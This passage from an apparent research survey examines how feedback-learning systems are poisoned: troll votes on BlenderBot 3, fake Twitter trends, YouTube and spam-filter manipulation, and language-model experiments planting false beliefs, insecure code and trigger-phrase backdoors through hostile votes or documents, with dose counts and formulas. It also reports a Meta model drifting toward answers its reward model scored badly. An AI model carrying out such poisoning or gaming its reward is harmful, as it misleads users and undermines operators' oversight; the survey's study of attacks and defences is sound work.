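Meta tried to separate helpful users from trolls on its public chatbot, BlenderBot 3. The paper *BlenderBot 3* (2022) used "continual learning" to mean training in successive large batches, without updating the live model. Xu and colleagues presented a retrained version, BlenderBot 3x, about ten months after the bot's launch.

Roughly a quarter of the conversations were adversarial, but unreliable votes were a wider problem. Crowdworkers judged 90% of the messages that users liked to be good, but also 46% of those flagged as inappropriate and 53% of those flagged as nonsensical. Weighted by the number of votes of each kind, these results suggest that crowdworkers disagreed with about half of all dislikes and 30% of all votes. Dislikes were still informative, because crowdworkers rejected disliked messages far more often than messages with no vote, of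 which they rejected only about 18%.

Much of this disagreement probably reflects taste or carelessness. Users in adversarial conversations were not consistently worse judges than other users. Crowdworkers agreed with these users' "nonsensical" flags slightly more often than with other users', and with their "inappropriate" flags slightly less often. A troll filter therefore has to distinguish hostile votes from many honest ones that also look wrong.

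Ju and colleagues developed their filters on artificial data in which half of the users were trolls and each user contributed about ten messages. The most successful filter splits the data into several parts, trains a classifier on all but one, and compares the classifier's predictions with users' labels in the part held back. It repeats this for every part to measure how often each user disagrees with the classifier. It then drops everything from users who disagree too often and removes only individual suspicious labels from everyone else.

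The filter cut the classifier's error rate from 31% to 12% when trolls reversed most of their labels. Judging each label separately, without regard to the user, reduced the error rate only to 19%. Knowing exactly which of the trolls' labels were false would have reduced it to 8%. When every user was honest, the filter raised the error rate from 4% to 5% because it discarded some good data.

The filter failed against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who sent only subtly abusive messages and labelled them all safe. It raised the error rate from 21% to 28%, and none of the other methods improved on ordinary training. One likely reason is that the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such abuse, so the classifier could not learn that the trolls' labels were wrong. Attackers could also spread their votes over many accounts, since an account that votes once has no record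 to check.

The benefit was much smaller on real votes. Xu and colleagues filtered about 94,000 likes and dislikes with a version of the filter that removes whole users, and the accuracy of a reward model trained on them rose from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on about 23,000 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, although crowdworkers also labelled the test, which favours that model. The gain from filtering may have been small because few votes were hostile or because the filter missed most of the hostile ones.

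The public conversations were still useful. Xu and colleagues trained BlenderBot 3x on users' votes, crowdworkers' labels and existing safety data, and evaluators judged 94.4% of its responses to be good, compared with 85.3% for the original BlenderBot 3.

### How often other operators update

Few operators publish how often they update a language model that learns from its users, and Cursor's intervals are unusually short. Jackson and colleagues wrote in their account of Tab that most other providers release a new model only every few months. OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o, for example, came about ten weeks apart.

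| System | Time between versions | Feedback used in training | Disclosed check before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | Accepted and rejected suggestions | None described |
| Cursor Composer | As little as 5 hours | Users' responses to the agent's work | Coding tests, including CursorBench |
| Meta's AI characters | About a month | Mainly paid annotators' choices, with some user signals | Automated tests, attacks by testers and a week-long A/B test |
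| BlenderBot 3 | About ten months to the first retrained version | Crowdworkers' labels and users' votes | Human evaluation |

These periods may change. Cursor has since announced its acquisition by SpaceX. A page headed "Cursor is now Grok Build" still lists Cursor's post about releasing several checkpoints a day, but this doesn't show that the loop still runs at that speed.

A short update period also lets attackers learn faster. If they can see the effect of their feedback in the next version, they get at least twelve attempts a day with Tab and four or five with Composer, compared with about twelve a year with monthly releases.

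Every month, Meta retrains the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes eight versions deployed between August 2024 and April 2025. Meta compared each new version with the old one in a seven-day A/B test, typically giving each 10% of traffic. It found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering, so the main reward came from trained annotators. It kept only two of the user signals it tried, thumbs-up reactions and whether the user kept talking, and used them to select training examples. It also capped each character at 3% of the sampled conversations, which would limit the influence of a crowd that flooded one character with messages.

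Version 12 got worse without any attack. The reward model preferred its answers to the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from the public, well above the usual 50 to 65%, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from Meta's internal testers. In the A/B test, a measure of how much people used the characters fell by 2.9%. The model had also begun to overuse emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the model to produce answers that the reward model couldn't score reliably, and Meta now treats such a gap between the two percentages as a warning. The same comparison might expose some attacks, because hostile users can't easily become internal testers.

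When honest users rarely give feedback, a small number of attackers can supply much of it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes experimental versions of the Meta AI chatbot trained to attract "Love" reactions, which users give to about 0.1% of its messages. At that rate, a million replies to honest users would receive about 1,000 Love reactions. Attackers who sent another 1,000 messages and loved every reply would supply half of the reactions with about 0.1% of the traffic. Tab is less exposed to this because honest users respond to every suggestion they see.

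Attackers would have needed 10,000 loved messages to account for a tenth of those in Han and colleagues' training data. Nobody has measured how that would have affected the chatbot. Han and colleagues tried to filter out reactions that rewarded unsafe answers, but this helped so little that they left the data largely unfiltered and relied on a separate safety reward.

Ordinary user reactions were enough to teach the model to say goodbye too often. People tend to love a friendly farewell, and the version with the strongest Love reward received 28% more Love reactions but used "bye" in 2.8% of its responses, up from 0.7%. It sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still typing. Training one version took one to two days on 256 high-end chips, so an operator could not have repeated the process every few hours with the same equipment.

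Other coding tools still train on prepared data. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning, as Cursor does, but on a fixed mixture of about 180,000 examples. User behaviour can affect this kind of training data only when the developer assembles a new mixture.

### Personal agents that learn from a few people

The loop can run on far less feedback when a model serves only a few people. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built for OpenClaw, an agent that carries out tasks on its user's computer. A judge model reads the user's next message, or the result of the agent's last command, and votes on whether the previous action was good, bad or neutral. The majority vote becomes the reward. If the user has corrected the agent, the judge also writes a short hint, and training moves the agent toward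 the answer it would have given with the hint. The agent keeps working while a separate program updates its weights after every 16 samples.

Wang and colleagues tested an agent with three simulated users. A student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted warm comments. They counted the sessions until the agent's first reply met a user's preference three sessions in a row. The agent took an average of 15 sessions when each user had a separate model and about 10 when all three shared one. Two systems that saved lessons as text took about 15 sessions in either arrangement.

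Sharing a model was faster, but each person's feedback then changed the weights behind everyone else's agent. The simulated users were all consistent and well-meaning, so the experiment did not test sabotage. A hostile user who supplied eight of the 16 samples in an update would control half of its feedback, whereas an attacker seeking the same share of a Composer batch would have to supply billions of tokens.

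## Attacks on live recommenders, trending lists and spam filters

On some public platforms, outsiders can time an attack without the operator's help because they can see both the hostile inputs and the resulting list. In the fastest well-documented case, attackers put a fake topic on Twitter's list of trends in about five minutes. Researchers waited two or three days to check attacks on product and video recommendations, and an attack on a spam filter that retrains weekly could take a week to have any effect. But outsiders rarely know how the ranking program works or which inputs it discards, so these studies are better at measuring how long an attack takes than how much hostile input it needs.

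### Fake trends in five minutes

Twitter (now X) listed popular topics for each country and worldwide, and refreshed the lists every five minutes. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) found that people in Turkey were selling places on these lists. Each seller controlled a large set of accounts, some fake and some hijacked from real people. At a chosen moment, each account posted one tweet containing the client's slogan and some random dictionary words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". The random words were probably meant to get past Twitter's spam filter. A few minutes later the accounts deleted the tweets.

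Twitter's program still counted the deleted tweets because it calculated the trending list from all the tweets in some recent period without checking whether they still existed. In 1,166 of 1,650 attacks (70.6%), every attack tweet that the researchers could find had been deleted before the topic appeared on the list. Deletion also hid the attack, since people who clicked on the trend saw no gibberish, nobody could report the tweets as spam, and the owners of hijacked accounts were less likely to notice anything.

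Elmas and colleagues learned the pattern by giving a test account's password to a scheme that promised free followers. The scheme posted 563 tweets from the account over six months. The researchers then searched an archive that held 1% of all tweets and recorded deletions. They flagged a trend if the archive held at least four deleted random-word tweets about it and more than 45% of all random-word tweets about it had been deleted. On trends they had labelled by hand, this rule raised no false alarms and missed about 1% of attacks. In tweets from June 2015 to September 2019, it found 19,485 fake or boosted keywords and 108,682 accounts that had taken part.

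To measure speed, the researchers recorded the top 50 trends every five minutes during the summer of 2019. Attacked topics typically reached the list about five minutes after the midpoint of the tweeting, compared with a median of 63 minutes for other topics. Most entered in the top five. Attacked topics stayed for a median of 105 minutes, compared with 60 for other top-ten trends. On an average day, attacks accounted for 47.5% of the topics in Turkey's top five and 19.7% of those in the worldwide top ten. The Turkish share peaked at 68.4%, four days before the rerun of Istanbul's mayoral election.

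In the formula T = D / h + W, almost all of T was W, the wait for the next refresh, because the accounts could deliver the whole dose at once. The dose, D, is less clear. Four tweets in a 1% sample correspond to roughly 400 real tweets, each from a different account, but that was the smallest attack the researchers could reliably detect, and smaller ones may also have worked. Their estimate that 94.8% of attacks succeeded also leaves out attempts too small to detect.

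A fake trend soon drops off the trending list, so it is not drift in the strict sense, but its effect on people can last longer. In September 2018 an attack put a slogan meaning "Syrians get out" on the list, and many real users started using it. News reports and academic papers later described the trend as a spontaneous public outburst. The attack tweets were gone, so anyone who collected the remaining tweets would have reached the same conclusion.

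Elmas and colleagues warned Twitter about the flaw in July 2019 and again in June 2020. According to *Mass scale manipulation of Twitter Trends discovered* (2021), a statement from the researchers' university, EPFL, Twitter acknowledged the flaw both times but declined to change anything after the first warning and stopped answering emails after the second. The attacks were still going on in February 2021, 19 months after the first warning and more than five years after the earliest known case. A follow-up paper, *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023), describes the same method, with accounts usually posting within a minute and taking part in several attacks. It is unclear whether X has since changed how it counts deleted posts.

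Twitter removed many of the accounts, and about 45% had gone by July 2020, although some owners may have closed their own. Two of the six main groups of accounts stopped attacking in February 2019, but three new groups had started by April. Elmas and colleagues recommended that Twitter instead change its calculation to lower a topic's rank for each deleted tweet. Reddit ranks posts by the votes they have at the time of the calculation, so voting and then withdrawing the votes probably wouldn't work there. Attackers on Twitter could have responded to such a change by leaving their tweets up, but that would have exposed the gibberish to readers and the hijacking to the accounts' owners.

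### Steering one person's recommendations

A personalised list can change even faster, though the attacker reaches only one person at a time. In 2013, Xing, Meng and colleagues built web pages that made a visitor's browser send hidden requests to YouTube, Google or Amazon (*Take This Personally*). The requests made it look as if the visitor had watched a certain video on YouTube or searched for a certain phrase on Google. The service then added the false action to the visitor's history and used it to choose what to show next.

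On new YouTube accounts, the attack worked every time. For each of the 100 popular channels the researchers promoted, the channel's videos filled both personalised slots beside all 114 test videos. Real accounts were harder to steer. When the researchers promoted one little-known channel to 22 volunteers, 14 saw its videos beside all three videos they then chose to watch. Among ten volunteers' accounts examined more closely, those with longer viewing histories tended to be less affected, presumably because honest views diluted the false ones. There were exceptions, including an account with almost 3,500 past views that showed the promoted videos nearly 80% of the time.

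The Google experiments measured brief and lasting effects separately. Google used a person's last few searches as context for the next one, so one to three false searches could change the results immediately. This raised 371 (44%) of the 846 websites that were already on the first page but not at the top. To test for a lasting effect, the researchers sent 25 false searches and then 20 unrelated ones to clear the recent context. Only 851 of 4,959 websites (17%) still ranked higher than before. Google accepted about 50 hidden searches a minute, so the 25 false searches took around 30 seconds.

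To reach the 17%, the researchers tried 25 random sets of phrases for each website and counted a success if any set worked. An attacker could do the same on a spare account before targeting anyone, but an attacker with only one attempt would do worse. Attacks that had worked on new accounts also worked on ten volunteers' accounts in 97% of cases for the brief effect and 78% for the lasting one.

Xing and colleagues did not establish how long the YouTube effect lasted, because the volunteers checked their recommendations immediately after the attack. The volunteers' histories showed that YouTube was still using videos they had watched two weeks earlier, so a false view could probably affect recommendations for at least that long.

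In one of the YouTube tests, the researchers uploaded two short videos and asked volunteers to watch one after the other. After 65 views of the first and 68 of the second, a false view of the first was enough to make YouTube recommend the second. The volunteers' views had linked the two videos, which could affect what YouTube recommended to anyone who watched the first.

### Making two items look related

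Many recommenders have relied on such links. They count joint views, meaning the number of times that people viewed two items together, and recommend items that share many. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, studied how to forge these links. Popular items share viewers with almost everything, so a recommender also has to adjust for popularity. On YouTube the similarity of items i and j was in effect:

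similarity(i, j) = joint views of i and j / (views of i × views of j)

Suppose that video A has one free place beside it and that videos B and C compete for it. A's own views lower both scores equally, so the place goes to whichever video has more joint views with A relative to its own total. In this invented example, an attacker wants to promote C:

| | Total views | Joint views with A | Joint views as a share of total |
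|---|---|---|---|
| Video B | 500 | 50 | 10.0% |
| Video C before the attack | 100 | 2 | 2.0% |
| Video C after nine fake joint views | 109 | 11 | 10.1% |

Nine fake joint views are enough. If C had started with 10,000 views and 200 joint views, also 2%, the attacker would have needed 889. The number of fake views needed grows with the real traffic on the promoted item, so obscure items are the easiest to promote. A site can limit such attacks by not recommending items below a minimum number of views.

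An employee might know all the counts in the table, but an outsider on YouTube sees only total views and the recommendations, and on Amazon or eBay only the recommendations. Yang and colleagues showed how to estimate the rest. The attacker creates a new item and adds fake joint views with A until the item appears beside A. The number needed gives a rough estimate of the score required to appear there. The attacker can then calculate how to divide a limited number of fake joint views among many popular items, so that the target appears beside as many of them as possible. The same method can push a competitor's item off the lists by strengthening other links.

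The researchers tested the attack on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn by repeatedly opening the chosen pages in the same browser session. They checked the recommendations after 48 to 72 hours and repeated the process for about 21 days, long enough for seven to ten rounds. The abstract reports that the attack was feasible and effective on real services.

The two or three days are an upper limit on the wait W for an attempt that worked, because a site might have changed its recommendations within an hour. The researchers also couldn't see the sites' internal counts, so when an attempt failed, they couldn't tell whether they had sent too few fake views, the site had discarded them, or it hadn't updated yet.

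Some proposed defences make the attacker's calculation less accurate, such as displaying 3,827 views as "3,500+" or "2,000+". Others limit fake views by testing whether a visitor is human or by counting only registered users. Registration is easy to get around, but it would give the site a history to examine for each account.

### When YouTube removes fake views

YouTube deletes views that it considers fake, but if its recommender has already used them, the video may have gained a real audience by then. Castaldo, Frasca and colleagues (2022), in *Doing data science with platforms crumbs*, tried to measure how late the deletions come. They recorded the hourly view counts of 270,133 videos from 1,064 French news and politics channels for a week after each video appeared. YouTube does not publish deletions, so they looked for hours in which a count fell, and trained a program to estimate the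 deletions that new views had hidden.

They found that YouTube had deleted views from 61% of the videos. The deleted views totaled about 22.5 million, or 0.5% of all views, but on a few channels they were equivalent to 40%. Most deletions came between 4 and 6 pm, which suggests that YouTube ran its main check once a day. Most videos on YouTube's trending page were less than a day old, so a video could have appeared on the page and dropped off it before the check.

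On average, only about 10% of deletions came before a video had reached 80% of its real views, and 54% came after real viewing had stopped. These figures don't establish how long detection took, because Castaldo and colleagues could see when YouTube removed a fake view but not when the view had arrived. If many fake views arrived late, YouTube might have removed them promptly.

Channels with more fake views also had more real ones, and Castaldo and colleagues suggest that the fake views may have helped attract the real ones. They acknowledge that their data can't show whether this happened. Fake views rose almost in proportion to real views, which would also happen if YouTube rejected a similar small percentage of views on every channel.

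In *A View into YouTube View Fraud*, Kuchhal and Li (2022) had a better idea of when the fake views began. They studied a scheme on 123Movies, a popular pirate streaming site, that made visitors watch at least 30 seconds of a YouTube video before their film. Because the viewers were real people, their views were probably harder to detect than a bot's. Kuchhal and Li collected the promoted videos for nine months and recorded many of their view counts daily. For nearly 22,000 videos, they could measure the change in views starting within 12 hours of first seeing the promotion.

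Most of these videos gained views in the first few days, sometimes thousands. Within a week, the median video had fewer views than at the first measurement. YouTube was evidently removing many views, though Kuchhal and Li could not tell which views were fake. Over 70% of the channels promoted only one video through the scheme, which suggests that most customers were dissatisfied.

A few days of inflated popularity could still matter for news, since the French videos received only 3% of their first week's views on the seventh day. Neither study could determine whether the recommender used the fake views before YouTube corrected the public count. YouTube might withhold suspicious views from training before it corrects the count, much as SONA's developers filter flagged traffic before training. If it doesn't, the correction will not undo what the recommender learned from the fake views.

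### Poisoning a spam filter

Spam filters were among the first widely used systems to keep learning from their users' data. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it appears in spam and in legitimate email. Apart from an adjustment for rare words, the score is:

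score = s / (s + l)

Here s is the share of spam emails that contain the word, and l is the share of legitimate emails that contain it. A score near 1 suggests spam. The filter combines the scores of the most informative words in a message and labels the message spam, legitimate or unsure.

The attackers wanted the filter to block so much legitimate email that people would turn it off. They sent emails containing almost every word in a dictionary. The filter's owner would correctly label these as spam, so the attackers did not need to falsify any labels. Suppose there are 5,000 emails of each kind, and the word "invoice" appears in 50 legitimate ones (1.0%) and 10 spam ones (0.2%). Its spam score is 0.2 / (0.2 + 1.0), or 0.17. After 101 attack emails, the word appears in 111 of 5,101 spam emails, and its score rises to 0.69. The same emails also raise the scores of thousands of other ordinary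 words.

With 10,000 emails in the training data, 101 attack emails were enough to make the filter useless for most people. That is only 1% of the emails, but the attack emails were very long. At 204 attack emails, or 2%, they contained at least 6.4 times as many words as all the original emails together, so more than 86% of the words in the training data came from the attack. A filter that ignored very long messages would presumably have been much harder to ruin with so few emails.

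A narrower attack needed less text per email. Nelson and colleagues imagined a company that could guess some of the words in a competitor's bid and wanted to stop a customer from receiving it. They used 300 attack emails against a filter trained on 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter changed its label for 60% of the 20 target emails. Other mail would be largely unaffected, so the victim would be less likely to notice.

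The experiment used archived email, and Nelson and colleagues assumed that an organisation would retrain its filter periodically, for example weekly. With weekly retraining, an attacker could send 101 emails in minutes and then wait up to seven days for them to affect the filter. The delay gives the operator time to examine the emails. One defence they tested measured each email's effect on a small trial filter and kept those that did serious damage out of the training data. It greatly reduced the effect of the dictionary attack.

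Google reported large campaigns to skew Gmail's spam filter in 2017 and 2018. A spammer with many Gmail accounts can supply false labels by marking spam as "not spam", which the attackers Nelson and colleagues studied could not do. We can't infer from the campaigns' existence how much they changed the filter or how many false labels that took.

### How realistic the small doses are

Most research on poisoning recommenders is done offline on old data. Researchers add fake users to a public dataset, train a recommender on it and count how many real users would see the promoted item. These attacks have typically needed fake accounts equal to at least 1% of all users. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to between 0.05% and 0.1%. On a service with a million users, that would mean 500 to 1,000 fake accounts instead of at least 10,000.

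One attack promotes a target item indirectly. The attacker first finds a "trigger" item that is easy to recommend to the intended audience. Fake accounts then interact with both the trigger and the target. The recommender learns to associate the two and starts recommending the target to people who like the trigger.

The effects were small. In a set of Amazon book reviews, ten fake accounts (0.1%) put the target book among the top 20 recommendations for 1.14% of the intended audience. Without the attack, or with an older attack of the same size, the book was in nobody's top 20. Five accounts achieved 0.38%. These percentages are consistent with 12 and 4 people out of 1,050, so the results may rest on a handful of users. In a set of film ratings, a single fake account raised the share of the audience who were recommended the target film from 5.8% to 6.2%. But the older attack, also meant to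 promote the film, lowered it to 5.4%, so a difference of this size could be chance.

It is also uncertain whether these results extend to a million users. Five accounts moved a recommender with about 20,000 users, but nobody has shown that 500 would do the same on a service fifty times as large. The mathematical bounds on the effort an attack requires depend on how the system learns. Mao and colleagues say they did not test the attack against a platform's full defences, such as bot detection.

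The price of accounts may not be the main obstacle. At the average American price that the University of Cambridge found for text-message verification, verifying 500 accounts would cost about $130 and verifying 10,000 would cost about $2,600. A small business could have afforded even the older attacks at those prices.

Many published attacks assume that the attacker knows every user's ratings, which only the operator does. Aiolli, Conti and colleagues tested what an outsider could do with ratings collected from a site's public pages, in *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*. From this partial data, an attacker could identify up to 65% of the most similar users or items on a medium-sized dataset, and up to 90% on a small one. Attacks using this data still usually failed, though some worked on the smaller datasets. Li, Lou and colleagues also considered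 existing attacks impractical on real websites, but proposed one they believed was practical.

These results are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues because the attackers worked under different conditions. Aiolli and colleagues used standard attacks on a recommender that compares users' ratings, and their attackers planned everything in advance from the collected data. Yang and colleagues' attackers could add some fake views, look at the live recommendations and try again. This feedback can make up for much of the information an attacker lacks. Mao and colleagues' attackers fall in between, since they had half of the dataset but did not know which recommender they were attacking.

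### Fans who reorder their playlists

Some groups could steer a recommender without fake accounts. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (*Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, 2024) asked whether fans could promote a little-known musician by adding one song to each of their playlists. They used a public version of a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed, and trained it on a million Spotify playlists. The model uses the order of the songs in a playlist to recommend what comes next.

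The position of the new song mattered a great deal. Putting it in the same place in every playlist achieved little, because the model recommends only the highest-scoring songs and a song that falls just short isn't recommended at all. The fans did better by concentrating on particular neighbouring songs. In one strategy, they inserted the new song just before whichever popular song appeared most often in their playlists, so that the training data showed it many times in similar surroundings. In another, they put it straight after the rarest song in each playlist. Nearly half of the songs in the data appeared only once, so a single example could be most of the training data on what follows such a song.

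Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measured the result as amplification:

amplification = (share of playlists that receive the song as a recommendation) / (share of training playlists that the fans changed)

This version applies to a new song, which would otherwise receive no recommendations. An amplification of 1 means that the song's exposure matches the fans' share of the data. As few as 60 playlists in a million (0.006%) achieved an amplification of up to 25, so the model would have recommended the song for up to about 1,500 playlists in a million (0.15%). For the second strategy, the fans would need to know roughly how popular each song is, but they could estimate that from public playlists or streaming figures.

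The experiment measured how much manipulation it takes to change the recommendations, but not how long a live service would take to respond, because the researchers trained the model with the altered playlists already in the data. They also didn't have to get past Deezer's filters, although it isn't obvious what a filter should look for, because each account belongs to a real listener and each playlist differs from the original by one song. Other listeners lost little, because the model's remaining recommendations hardly changed.

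Whether such fans count as adversarial depends on what the operator wants. A streaming service might welcome more attention for new musicians, but a record company could ask its staff to do the same thing. Limiting each account's influence on the model would stop neither group, because each participant makes only one small change.

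## Experiments with poisoned feedback

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner trained the recommender themselves, so they knew exactly how many playlists their fans had changed. In similar experiments on language models, researchers mix a known number of hostile votes or documents into the training data, train the model and measure how its answers change. In some experiments about a hundred hostile examples were enough to control an answer, while in others thousands did very little. The attacker's goal and the way the researchers tested for success both explain much of the difference.

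### Voting for a false answer

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with only an ordinary user's access to a chatbot, who can type requests and vote answers up or down but can't edit what the model writes. Being unable to edit answers looks like a serious obstacle if the attacker wants the model to say, for example, that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle. If the model correctly answers that no such animal exists, the attacker has no false answer to upvote.

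The attacker gets around this by wording a request so that the model is about equally likely to give the true sentence or the false one, then upvotes the false one and downvotes the true one. If the model hardly ever produced the false sentence, the attacker would have little to upvote, and if it always did, training could not make the sentence more likely. Models turned out to be easy to balance this way. GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, and two much smaller models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B, gave it 47% and 68% of the time.

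No other user would type such an odd request, but some of the preference for the false sentence carries over to a plain question about wags. More carries over if the attacker's request also includes that question.

Hillel and colleagues trained mainly with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a form of preference tuning designed for single thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It needs neither comparisons between answers nor a separate reward model. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, averaged over all the votes:

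loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

r = ln(probability of the answer under the new weights / its probability under the old weights)

Here f is +1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. r is positive if training has made an answer more likely. The formula subtracts z, the average of r over the answers the new model would give, so an upvoted answer has to gain more than those answers have on average. The constant β, which was 0.1 in these experiments, sets how strongly the loss responds.

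Before training, r and z are both 0, so every vote contributes a loss of 0.5. If training doubles the probability of an upvoted answer while z stays near 0, r becomes 0.69 and the loss falls to about 0.48. Halving the probability of a downvoted answer lowers the loss by the same amount, and the calculation is the same whether the vote is sincere or hostile.

In the main experiment, Zephyr-7B learned from 2,000 votes, of which 200 were hostile. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers used in place of votes from ordinary users. The researchers then asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal.

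| What the model had learned from | How often it chose the false statement |
|---|---|
| No votes | 5% |
| Hostile votes on the balanced request | 51% |
| Hostile votes on the balanced request with the plain question added | 65% |
| False answers that the researchers wrote directly into the data | 97% |

A model that guessed at random would score 50% on this test, so the 51% shows that the votes destroyed the model's preference for the true statement, but not that the model had come to prefer the false one. The 65% is better evidence of that.

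Ordinary testing would probably have missed the change. On TinyMMLU, a short exam covering many subjects, the model scored 63.2% before training, 62.9% after training on the false answers written directly into the data, and around 60% after the voting attacks.

Hillel and colleagues also tried to plant false financial news, such as a sudden fall in the stock market. They varied the number of hostile votes and the number of ordinary votes separately. Without any hostile votes, Zephyr already chose the false headline 34% of the time. This rose to 81% with 200 hostile votes in a dataset of 2,000, and to 73% with 100 hostile votes and 10,000 ordinary ones. The hostile share was about ten times smaller in the second case, but the rate was only eight percentage points lower, so they concluded that success depends mainly on the number of hostile votes. They suggest that hostile votes all move the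 model in the same direction, while ordinary votes concern other subjects and do little to counteract them.

### Choosing a falsehood and writing one

The attack mostly failed when Hillel and colleagues asked the model open-ended questions instead of asking it to pick between two statements, a request few people make of a chatbot. Up to 2,000 hostile votes in a dataset of 5,000 did not make the model describe invented animals as real or report the false news. With 5,000 hostile votes in a dataset of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. Writing the false answers directly into the data succeeded on 93% of open-ended questions, so preference tuning can teach a model to state such things, but votes on the contrived two-statement request were far less effective.

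Insecure code was much easier to plant. The attackers voted for programs that skip checking a website's identity, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the connection. With 200 hostile votes out of 2,000, the model skipped the check in 60% of open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues think this worked better because the model already knew both ways of writing the code, so the votes only had to make the insecure one more likely. Accepting an invented animal as real requires the model to contradict what it has learned.

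This result is uncomfortable for operators of fast-learning coding tools, though Cursor's reward and batch sizes are very different from the experiment's.

The attack also works with direct preference optimisation (DPO), but its strength varies a great deal between training methods. DPO uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and widens the gap between their probabilities. With the same prompts and the same 10% of hostile data, DPO produced poisoned choices at a rate of 11% and poisoned open-ended answers at a rate of 5%. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to KTO's, but 11% is far below the 51% or 65% found with KTO.

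*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap between the answers a model prefers and the answers it writes. The researchers poisoned 10% of the pairs in a DPO dataset so that a model would express hostility to AI when the subject came up. Two models learned to prefer the hostile answer on nearly all of the poisoned training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote to new prompts. One likely reason is that DPO can teach a preference by making the rejected answer less likely, without making the preferred one likely enough for the model to write it.

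The experiments in *LLM Hypnosis* have other limits. The trained models had about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models have, and the GPT-5 test covered only the balancing of answers. Ratings from a public dataset stood in for ordinary users, so no honest users voted on the attacker's subject. The experiments included only one round of training, so we don't know whether honest votes in later rounds would undo the change or more hostile votes would strengthen it.

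No filter examined the votes either. The abstract of *LLM Hypnosis* describes a single user causing system-wide changes, but an operator could easily spot one account casting 200 votes on near-identical requests. Varying the wording would make the votes less conspicuous. Hillel and colleagues found that varied wording didn't weaken the attack and slightly strengthened it on open-ended questions.

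### Does the count or the share matter?

Whether an attacker needs a fixed number of votes or a fixed share of them makes a large difference to big services. If an update learns from a million votes, 100 votes are only 0.01% of the total, while a 1% share is about 10,000 votes. The sweep in *LLM Hypnosis* favours a fixed number, but 100 hostile votes among 10,000 ordinary ones is still a share of about 1%, so the sweep doesn't show that 100 would work among a million.

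The best evidence that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, whatever the model's size, comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and was meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger does. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text.

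The same pattern held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models on example answers. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. From the results they fitted a formula for the success rate, where n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

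By this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples for 80% success in a dataset of 1,000, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas might fit about as well, but the raw results also show that the amount of clean data made little difference. In a similar test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the model switch to German after a trigger at least 80% of the time, again across a hundredfold range of dataset sizes. The learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, mattered more. With 1,000 examples, raising it cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

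Unlike voters, these attackers could write the training text themselves. They also had the advantage of targeting a strange trigger phrase. Such phrases almost never appear in honest data, so adding more honest data doesn't contradict what the poisoned examples teach about them. Hillel and colleagues gained the same advantage by inventing animals, which no honest user had voted on.

Honest votes on the same question can outweigh hostile ones. Suppose 100 hostile voters prefer a false answer to a true one and 300 honest voters prefer the true one. A reward model that fits these votes with the Bradley-Terry formula will give the false answer a 25% chance of winning and score it about 1.1 points lower than the true answer. A million votes on other subjects need not change that, but another 300 honest votes on this question would cut the chance to about 14%. The result depends on the hostile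 share of votes on that one question, not of all votes, as with Cursor Tab's suggestions for a rarely used library.

### Why some attacks need a few per cent

Studies of poisoned preference data usually report the percentage of data altered. RLHFPoison, an early attack, manipulated a model by corrupting the human comparisons used to train its reward model. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) made the broadest comparison, covering 21 models with about half a billion to 14 billion parameters. One of its attacks altered 3% of the preference pairs so that a trigger sentence would make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. The other altered 5% to make triggered answers worse in some respect, such as helpfulness or honesty.

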